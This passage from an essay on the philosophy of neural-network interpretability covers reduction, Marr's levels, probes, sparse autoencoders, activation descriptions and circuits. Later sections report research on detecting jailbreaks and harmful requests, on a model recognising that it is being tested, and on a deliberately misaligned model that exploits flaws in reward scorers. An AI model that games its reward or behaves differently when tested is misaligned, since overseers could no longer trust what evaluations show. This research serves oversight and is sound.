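Fodor accepted that each individual payment is a physical event. He argued that payment as a type doesn't match any physical type, so his argument is compatible with supervenience.

Jaegwon Kim answered in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) with the example of jade. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we test a thousand samples and all happen to be jadeite, we have learned little about nephrite, so "jade" is a poor category for generalising. Kim argued that the same applies to mental states such as pain. If the physical states that realise pain differ between species as much as Fodor supposes, we shouldn't expect scientific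 laws about pain in general. Instead, there would be laws about human pain, octopus pain and so on, and each could reduce to physical facts about that species. Kim called these local reductions.

The two XOR networks show how far each side is right. The rival's hidden units are g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and its output is g1 + g2. The table omits h3 because it does not affect the toy network's output.

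| x1 | x2 | Toy network: h1, h2 | Rival: g1, g2 | y in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose the output controls a lamp. "The network computes XOR" explains why flipping either switch always toggles the lamp. This explanation applies to both networks and to any other that computes XOR. A list of all the weights would be longer and would not apply to a network with different weights.

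The higher-level explanation loses everything that depends on the internals. Setting h2 to 0 makes the toy network wrong only on (1,1), where it outputs 2. Setting g2 to 0 makes the rival wrong only on (0,1), where it outputs 0. In the toy network, a new output could detect "both inputs on" by copying h2. In the rival, no new output reading the two hidden units could tell (0,0) from (1,1), because both inputs produce the same hidden activations.

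Even fairly thorough tests of behaviour could miss the difference, because the two networks' outputs differ only when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier case where both were 0.5. A test that varied one input between 0 and 1 while holding the other at either 0 or 1 would find identical outputs.

Kim is therefore right that findings about one network's internals may not carry over to another network of the same higher-level kind. But the kind can still support generalisations about whatever depends only on a network's outputs, such as the lamp, as Fodor argues.

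Some of the apparent multiplicity comes from describing the behaviour coarsely. Povich and Craver attribute this reply to Bechtel and Mundale, who think multiple realisation often results from pairing a vague description of the phenomenon with a precise description of the mechanism. If we also describe how the networks behave on fractional inputs, the rival no longer counts as doing the same thing. But more than one network still fits the description, because doubling h1's incoming weights and halving its output weight leaves the output unchanged on every input.

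Kim also worried that if the low-level arrangement is enough to produce an effect, the higher-level property seems to add nothing as a cause. Povich and Craver discuss a neuron that fires and releases neurotransmitter. On each occasion, some exact arrangement of ions and channels constitutes the nerve impulse, but rearranging the ions doesn't affect the release unless it changes the membrane's voltage. If a cause is something that makes a difference, the relevant cause is the impulse, not the exact arrangement of ions and channels. This justifies experimenting on variables coarser than single units, though it doesn't settle what the impulse is made of or whether it has causal powers of its own.

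### Marr's levels and levels of mechanism

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers what physically carries out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register, which performs addition. It might represent numbers in decimal or binary, and with decimals it would add the last digits first and carry when the sum reaches ten. Gears or silicon circuits could carry out either procedure.

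Both XOR networks have the same description at the computational level. At the algorithmic level, the toy network counts the active inputs and corrects the count when it reaches two, while the rival checks for a difference in each direction. Below that, the same algorithm can have different implementations, as when the toy network with h1 doubled still counts and corrects but uses different weights.

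Work at one level can narrow the options at another. Someone who knows that a system computes XOR can rule out every purely linear design without inspecting the system's components. Conversely, a list of the components limits the algorithms the system could be running. He et al. (2024) argued that interpretability researchers had concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. To study deception, for example, researchers would first have to decide what counts as lying for an AI system and under what conditions it could lie. They could then ask how the system represents the truth and how it produces a false statement, and finally which components are involved.

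People often confuse Marr's levels with levels of mechanism, which Povich and Craver define in terms of parts and wholes. An item is at a lower mechanistic level than a system if it is part of the system and its activity contributes to what the system does. Marr's three levels all describe the same whole. "Counts and corrects" is a more detailed description of the toy network than "computes XOR", but both describe the whole network. The unit h2 is part of the network, and it can have its own description at each of Marr's levels. It detects when both inputs are on by subtracting 1 from their sum and replacing negative results with 0, on whatever hardware runs the network.

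Craver has proposed mutual manipulability as a test for whether a part contributes to the behaviour of a whole. Changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole should change the part. The unit h2 passes because setting it to 0 changes the answer on (1,1), and switching the network's input from (1,0) to (1,1) changes h2. The unit h3 also responds to the input, but it fails because changing it never affects y. Passing the test is sufficient for being a contributing part, but not necessary. Povich and Craver mention the walls around an engine's pistons, which contribute without changing, and redundant parts, which can be removed one at a time without any visible effect.

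By this definition, the layers of a neural network are not levels of mechanism. A later layer receives the output of an earlier one, but the earlier layer is not part of it. Povich and Craver make the same point about the brain, where neuroscientists call one visual area "higher" than another because it comes later in processing. Mechanistic levels also have no universal ranking. They write that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses.

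### Are mechanistic explanations reductive?

Philosophers who agree on the definition of a mechanism still disagree about whether explaining something by its mechanism counts as reducing it. Couch thinks it doesn't, and rejects three notions of reduction.

The strictest notion of reduction is type identity, the claim that a higher-level property is identical to a lower-level one, as being water is being H2O. Couch objects that a nerve cell can send a signal but none of its ions can, so the cell's behaviour isn't the same property as any behaviour of its parts. Multiple realisation, in which different lower-level properties can realise the same higher-level one, is a further obstacle. A second notion, which Couch associates with the philosopher John Bickle, is that only the lowest levels matter and scientists should concentrate on them. Couch replies that researchers also need to study whole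 cells, for example by stimulating a cell and recording its response. The third notion is strong decomposition, on which each part has its own job that can be studied separately. But whether a channel in a nerve cell opens depends on what the other parts are doing.

Couch's general argument is that parts explain nothing without their organisation, and that organisation belongs to the whole. The first claim is clearly correct, but the second depends on what the lower-level description includes. In a neural network, the weights specify the organisation, and nobody would leave them out of a low-level account. If a reductive account may cite the parts, their properties and their organisation, then the formula y = h1 − 2·h2, together with the formulas for h1 and h2, reductively explains the toy network. Couch does not object to this weak notion of reduction, but mentions it only in a footnote.

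Daniel Burnston, whom Couch cites against strong decomposition, defends a weaker kind in *Getting over Atomism* (2021). He agrees that what a part does can depend on its context, but argues that we can still assign it a function within a given context. For example, the unit h2 by itself detects that both inputs are on. Because h1 overcounts in this network, we can say that h2's function here is to correct the overcount.

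The same reply applies to an example that He and colleagues use to argue that low-level study isn't enough. In a well-known simulation of flocking, each bird follows rules such as steering towards the average heading of its neighbours. He and colleagues think nobody could discover such a rule by studying an individual bird. That is true if the bird is alone, but the rule describes what each bird does when others are nearby. The rule therefore still explains the flock by its parts, though discovering it requires observing the birds together.

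Povich and Craver's position is somewhere in between. They reject the layer-cake picture of science, in which sociology reduces to biology, biology to chemistry, and ultimately everything to particle physics. They expect many local explanations, each of a particular phenomenon and often drawing on several sciences. But they also hold that a mechanism's behaviour is nothing over and above the organised activity of its parts in their setting. Once a mousetrap's trigger has moved, its catch has slid and its bar has completed its arc, the trap has fired, and nothing else needs to happen. They prefer to say that the parts "constitute" the behaviour rather than that the two are identical. A chess rook can survive the loss of its plastic piece if the players replace it with a biscuit, so the rook is not identical to the piece of plastic.

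Molina Marchese (2026) defends the opposite answer to Couch's in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*. The paper argues that mechanistic explanations rely on recurring types of mechanism, and that identifying a phenomenon's type with the type of its mechanism is reduction, whatever mechanists say about wholes and parts. Most researchers do want results that apply to more than one system, but generalising about a mechanism does not require a type identity. We can explain how the toy network computes XOR without claiming that every network that computes XOR does it by counting. We could even find the same mechanism in a thousand networks and still allow for the rival.

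Whether mechanistic explanations are reductive depends on what "reductive" means. They explain a whole by its organised parts, which is reduction in the weak sense that Couch accepts. They don't require type identities or bridge laws between whole sciences, and they give no general reason to prefer the smallest parts. "Reductionism" is therefore a poor objection to mechanistic interpretability unless critics say which kind of reduction they object to.

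### When every weight is known

Neural networks are an unusually direct test of the idea that a complete account of the parts is enough to explain the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call them a prime example of "the pitfalls of reductionism". Researchers can inspect and change every part of a network. A physicist with the same access to the universe would know every particle and force in it and could move each atom at will. Yet nobody thinks that having a language model's weights amounts to understanding the model.

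The argument can be stated in three steps:

1. The weights and architecture determine everything the network does, including what it would do if someone changed an activation.
2. People who have all this information, and a computer to work out any particular result, may still not understand how the network does what it does.
3. So a complete low-level account is not sufficient for understanding.

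The conclusion holds even if explanations must be causal. Anyone with the list of weights can find out what would happen if some unit had a different value by making the change and running the network. The list is a complete causal account in that sense, and it trivially satisfies the mapping requirement, since every element of it corresponds to something in the network.

The argument doesn't establish that low-level accounts are the wrong kind of explanation. The toy network has few enough parameters that a reader can work from them to the idea of a count that needs correcting. That count is an intermediate variable, which we introduce to summarise what the arithmetic achieves. In a network with billions of weights, nobody can find such variables just by reading the weights.

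Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar conclusion. They say the variables that matter in a large network are generally neither neurons nor weights. Researchers have to propose these variables and look for evidence of them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. They also warn that low-level explanations may be hard, or even impossible, to turn into higher-level ones. A researcher could describe many small components correctly and still be unable to answer the question that prompted the work.

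The weights alone do not determine which intermediate variables an explanation should use. Even the toy network allows more than one choice. One description is that it counts the active inputs and subtracts 2 when both are on. Another is that it computes "at least one" and subtracts "both", since h1 − h2 is 1 when at least one input is on, h2 is 1 when both are, and y = (h1 − h2) − h2. Both descriptions match the activations of h1 and h2 on all four input combinations.

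Lillicrap and Kording doubt that trained weights have a description short enough to communicate, so they would instead study the short code that defines and trains the network. This may well be the best way to explain why networks of some type become good at recognising objects. However, it cannot explain why two networks trained with the same code on different data behave differently, or identify which part of a particular network to repair.

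### A microprocessor as a test case

The importance of choosing good variables raises the question of whether standard methods find them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried methods from neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502. This chip was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. They then built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. The simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, recording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

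Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each group is a little under 45 per cent of the chip's transistors. Other transistors were necessary for only one game, and someone might mistakenly conclude from this that a particular transistor is specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

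This would be a mistake, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game that needs a certain operation at start-up will fail without it. The lesion results correctly show the causal effect of removing a transistor on whether a game starts, but they reveal little about what the transistor does. A transistor whose removal has no effect may still be useful, since these games might not need it at start-up or another component might make up for its loss.

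Methods based on observation had similar problems. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, much like a neuron that responds to a certain kind of image, but the five they displayed had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. When they grouped transistors by their connections, they found several apparent types, although the chip has only one physical type. An analysis that summarised the activity during *Space Invaders* as six patterns did better. Some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but the analysis still didn't explain how the chip processes instructions.

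Engineers can explain the chip by its parts at several mechanistic levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to control registers, which store numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The chip is therefore a success of reductive explanation, and the study is not evidence against it. Jonas and Kording's methods failed because they did not recover the registers, adders and gates from data about transistors and games.

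This shows only a limited amount about other systems, because Jonas and Kording used the methods in a deliberately naive way and studied the chip only while it started three games. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also warn against generalising too easily, since a brain differs from a processor in many ways. But they argue that the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it is smaller, deterministic and completely accessible. Artificial networks share these advantages, except for size. Researchers who ablate single neurons in a language model and look for changes in some broad behaviour are doing much the same experiment, and risk misinterpreting the results in the same way.

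The more important difference may be how these systems came about. Engineers designed the chip in modules, so it had intermediate parts to find. Povich and Craver retell Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who are often interrupted. Tempus assembles each watch in one go and has to start again after every interruption. Hora builds stable components first and loses only the unfinished one. Simon concluded that evolved systems probably consist of parts within parts, each fairly independent of the others. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and does not assemble finished components, so the parable does not show that training favours modules, though training might do so for some similar reason. Povich and Craver also note that a regular network of simple nodes may have no intermediate levels between the nodes and the whole. Researchers have to find out case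 by case whether a trained network has them.

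## Descriptions of what a network represents

Statements such as "this layer encodes each word's part of speech" and "this unit responds to song titles" are descriptive accounts. Researchers produce them with methods ranging from small classifiers to language models that describe another model's activations in prose. Each method has produced convincing descriptions that turned out to mean less than they seemed to.

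### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through a network, records the activations, and labels each input for the property of interest. They then fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations and test it on new inputs. A linear probe, the most common kind, adds a constant to a weighted sum of the activations and classifies the property as present if the total is positive.

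In the toy network, a probe can read x1 perfectly from h3, but ablating h3 never changes y. A network can therefore contain information that it does not use. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the property from the activations, but researchers need a further experiment to show that the network uses it.

Knowing that information is present in a layer can still be useful. A linear probe on the raw inputs x1 and x2 gets XOR right in at most three of the four cases. The combination h1 − 2·h2 of the hidden units gets all four right, so the hidden layer has made XOR readable by a linear probe.

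The probe may also have learned the task by itself. A linear probe on all three hidden units of the toy network can fit any of the 16 ways of labelling four inputs "yes" or "no", so its perfect score on x1 is no evidence about x1 in particular. A probe restricted to h3 can fit only four of the 16 labellings, so its success is stronger evidence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a measurement to address this worry. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task with the same words and the same 45 tags, but gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task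 minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did not do meaningfully better than the linear one on real tags, and it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is which.

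*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity means we cannot tell whether the probe relied on something irrelevant. It does not prove that the property is missing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language, because it gives a word like "love" only one tag, when in real English the word can be a noun or a verb.

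Some researchers find a direction without training a classifier, by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. Memorisation is less of a concern with this method, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds a control for it that replaces the real direction with a random one. But neither control tests whether the network uses the information, so neither would have exposed h3.

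### Dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found spots in its brain that predicted which situations were emotional. When an analysis tests enough spots, some will match any pattern by chance, and this one had not corrected for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and applies the same kind of check to probes by testing them on randomly weighted networks.

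The test compares a probe on the trained network with probes on B copies that have random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In the first experiment, linear probes on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, classified 1,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the probes on random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. When the probes labeled parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did better than the probes on random copies.

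The other layers can still contain information about grammar and sentiment. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can often still identify which words a sentence contains, and the words alone give a lot of information about both properties. The comparison isolates what training added to the information already in the input.

A third experiment shows that training sometimes does add something. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the way a small language model, Pythia-160m, represents their names. A probe on the embeddings, which are the vectors the model assigns to words before any further processing, explained about 45 per cent of the variation. With random layers on top of the embeddings, this fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference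 was far too large to be chance. So the model builds up a representation of geography, but much of the probe's raw score comes from the embeddings.

### Labelling a unit by its strongest inputs

Probing requires a researcher to choose a property in advance. In another method, the researcher collects the inputs that activate a unit most and looks for what they have in common. In the toy network, h1 and h2 are both most active on (1,1), so this method would label both units "both inputs are on". That label fits h2 well enough, but h1 counts the active inputs, and its smaller value on (0,1) and (1,0) makes the network output 1 in those cases.

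Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a more troubling problem. A neuron can seem to represent different things in different datasets. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported label for the neuron.

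To find out how common this was, they ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top tens for neurons and in only 14 per cent of the random selections. But the annotators also found one in 82 per cent of the top tens for random directions, which nobody had reason to think meaningful. The average neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

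The likely explanation is geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest in each one. The patterns the annotators found were real, but often held only in a small part of the data. A label based on top inputs is safest when read as a description of a unit's highest activations in a particular collection of text.

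### Sparse autoencoders

If a network represents more features than it has neurons, single neurons are the wrong things to label. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find better ones. Researchers train it to take an activation vector x, turn it into a longer list of values z, most of them zero, and rebuild the vector from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc·(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is an item in the dictionary, and z_i says how strongly item i is present. The terms b_pre and b_enc are constants learned in training. The standard loss is

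L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activity in z, with λ setting the balance between them. The dictionary items have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the items longer and the values of z smaller. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses this variant on a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. Afterwards, researchers label each dictionary item by the inputs that activate it most strongly, usually using a language model to read them.

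A low loss shows that a few items at a time are enough to rebuild the activations, but not that the rest of the network responds to those items. The toy network's hidden layer, written as (h1, h2, h3), takes only three nonzero values: (1,0,0), (1,0,1) and (2,1,1). With the units themselves as the dictionary, (2,1,1) needs a total activity of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A single item of length 1 pointing in the same direction needs only √6, or about 2.45. With enough items available, the loss therefore favours one item for each value: "only x2 is on", "only x1 is on" and "both are on".

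All three labels are accurate, but removing the "both are on" item never changes the output. On the input (1,1), removing it changes the hidden layer from (2,1,1) to (0,0,0), but y stays 0 because the contributions of h1 and h2 within this item cancel. An experimenter who ablated dictionary items would conclude that the network does not use "both are on", while one who ablated units would find that the network depends on h2, which is active only when both are on.

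The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, one item often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that a small dictionary had one item for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same activations had three: one mainly for the letters, one for the digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

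In the toy network, for example, a dictionary of two items could use (2,1,1) for "both are on" and (1,0,½) for "exactly one is on", but h3 would be off by ½ whenever exactly one input is on. Adding a third item would remove this error by splitting "exactly one is on" into "only x1" and "only x2". The larger dictionary reconstructs the layer better, but the distinction it adds depends entirely on h3 and does not affect y.

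Feature splitting is a serious problem for the claim that a dictionary lists the network's real parts, because the list should not get longer when someone chooses a bigger dictionary. The coarse and fine features could all be real, as a genus and its species are. But then no single dictionary would be the complete list, and we would need evidence other than reconstruction to show which features matter for a given behaviour.

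### Random transformers and harmful requests

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the salmon test on sparse autoencoders. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a large language model wrote labels for 100 dictionary items. It then received passages with certain words marked and used each label to classify whether the marked words were the ones that activated the item.

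On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores were still meaningful, because they fell almost to chance in a further control, where every occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers in place of its usual embedding. The labels for the random networks correctly described items that responded to certain words, but those items did not come from training.

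Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, items in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random networks, they mostly still responded to only one word or a few. The usual scores also work in some settings. Earlier researchers had found a clear gap between trained and random networks for single-layer transformers and for transformers playing chess. A good average label score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, and the individual items deserve a closer look.

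In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the dictionaries were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 examples. Some included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. Others were harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a question about how many words the text has. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

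An ordinary linear probe identified harmful requests in unfamiliar examples better than sparse probes, which use only a few dictionary items. The researchers had expected the opposite, because an ordinary probe can pick up any accidental regularity in the training data, whereas a few meaningful items should capture the concept itself. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar examples and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A probe using a single dictionary item could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 items could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar examples.

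This is partly because the autoencoder discards relevant information. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstructed activations lost 0.048 on unfamiliar examples, compared with 0.002 on familiar ones. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from badly learned dictionary items and how much from the concept itself, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few components. They also doubt that there is a set of "true concepts" that a dictionary could recover.

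The dictionaries did reveal a flaw in the training data. An item for question marks was among the best at separating harmless from harmful examples, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the data, which also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison somewhat understates what the dictionaries contributed. Other researchers have found such flaws with simpler tools. DeepMind gave the method a lower priority after these results, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls it valuable and presents a new variant.

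### Putting activations into prose

A label for a dictionary item is usually a phrase, but language models can give more detailed descriptions of what a network represents. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, a method that trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. In one demonstration, a model had learned to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the secret word from the model's activations.

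An activation oracle is a very powerful probe, which makes it harder to tell how much the probe itself contributes to an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. A correct answer therefore shows that the activation contained enough information for a capable language model to work out the answer, but not that the model being studied had drawn the same conclusion.

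*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at Anthropic, that explains activations without being asked a question about them. One language model turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, and a second tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The system resembles a sparse autoencoder with prose in place of the list z. The paper measures success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model does no better than always giving the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

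This loss does not reward text for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on ordinary summaries. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' meaning.

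A bigger problem is that the texts often make false claims about the input, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a given claim was true. Anyone can check a claim about the input against the passage, but not a claim about what the model was planning or suspected.

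To check those claims, the researchers tested whether the descriptions changed when they should. Safety researchers need to know whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. The descriptions mentioned this recognition in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model itself never mentioned it. They also mentioned it in two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting test questions to look more natural made the mentions rarer or left them unchanged. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something relevant, but only in relative terms, so a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested.

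Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then wrote a line with a mouse or a house in it about half the time. This might only show that the edit promoted the word "mouse".

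A second intervention avoids that objection. A hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always answered with an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text and adding the resulting difference produced more odd answers than adding a random direction. The edit did not mention odd or even numbers, so the text apparently described something that influenced the choice.

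### The case for collecting descriptions

Biologists drew and classified organisms long before they could explain much about them. In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay in the *Circuits* series, Olah and colleagues compare interpretability to early microscopy. Robert Hooke described cells in 1665, and Theodor Schwann published a general theory of them in 1839. On this view, demanding a mechanism for every observation would tend to prevent the observations that a theory will eventually need.

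Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that some observations are so richly structured that they could hardly be an accident of the measurement, even if nobody has quantified them. For example, a person who sees cells through a microscope does not need a significance test. The argument works only if the structure comes from the object under study. Heap and colleagues found highly structured items in random networks, but that structure came from the text, and the labels alone did not show this.

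In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that some units in an image network detect curves. They supported the claim with the images that activated these units most, with artificial images of curves, and with rotated curves, which activated other units in the same family. They also read the weights leading into the units and built their own curve detectors by setting weights by hand, so their description of the units was already close to an explanation.

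A more practical defence is that descriptions can reveal things nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the natural language autoencoder's texts referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue to Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found examples with the prompt translated into English and the answer left in its original language. As they remark, it is hard to think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led them to these examples, and a direct question about Russian might have prompted the oracle to guess.

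In another trial, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. The model had learned from invented documents to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the natural language autoencoder had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of what it wrote may have come from what it had already learned from the documents rather than from the activations.

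A description that starts an investigation can be useful even if several of its details are wrong. The Russian case is convincing because the researchers found the faulty data. With only the texts, they would have had a plausible story from a system known to generate false information.

### From a label to part of an explanation

The label "both inputs are on" for h2 is correct on all four inputs, but a label must also hold for inputs that weren't used to choose it. If x1 could also be 2, the input (2,0) would give h2 = 1 even though x2 is off. "The amount by which the inputs' total exceeds 1" is a better label because it also holds for (2,0) and for fractional inputs. When tested on new inputs, the BERT labels failed, while the DeepMind probe for harmful intent did very well.

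Such a description also needs a null comparison. Suppose a layer had 1,000 units of the form ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b), with every weight and bias drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on 0. About 15 of them would be active only when both inputs are on. Finding such a unit in a large network is therefore not evidence that training produced a detector for this case, or that the network relies on it.

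Finally, changing the unit must have the effect that the label predicts. If h2 = 1 simply signalled that both inputs are on, setting h2 to 1 on the input (1,0) should give 0, the normal output for two active inputs. It gives −1, as in the earlier patching example. An experimenter who checked only for some effect would have counted this as a success. The description that correctly predicts −1 is that h2 = 1 subtracts 2 from h1's contribution to the output.

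Published findings rarely meet all of these conditions. The harmful-intent probe generalises extremely well, but Smith and colleagues did not test whether Gemma's behaviour depends on the direction it found. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" had the predicted effect and outperformed a random direction, but it was tested on a single artificial prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour on that prompt was brittle. The result supports a causal claim about that prompt, but a general claim about how the model represents rewards would need the same result on many others.

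## Circuits as explanations by parts

A label for a single unit becomes part of an explanation once experiments confirm what the unit does. Circuit analysis applies the same idea to many components. Researchers pick a behaviour, find the components that produce it and work out what each one contributes. Of all interpretability methods, this comes closest to explaining a whole by its parts and how they are organised.

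### Finding and testing a circuit

Researchers start by choosing a behaviour, a set of inputs and a numerical measure of success. They patch or ablate components to see which ones affect that measure, then study those components to work out a role for each. Finally, they test whether the resulting circuit is sufficient for the behaviour by ablating everything outside it, and whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit itself.

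In the toy network, the circuit for XOR consists of h1 and h2. Holding h3 at 0 leaves all four outputs correct. Holding h1 and h2 at 0 makes y equal 0 on every input, so the network gets two of the four cases wrong.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) carried out these steps on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. One simple way to get the right answer is to list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

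They measured success by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head brings information from earlier words to the current one, and is said to "attend" most to the words it takes the most information from. Each layer also has an MLP, a block of units like those in the toy network.

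Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen connections. This can isolate the head's direct effect on the output or on one other head, whereas ordinary activation patching changes everything later in the network that depends on the head.

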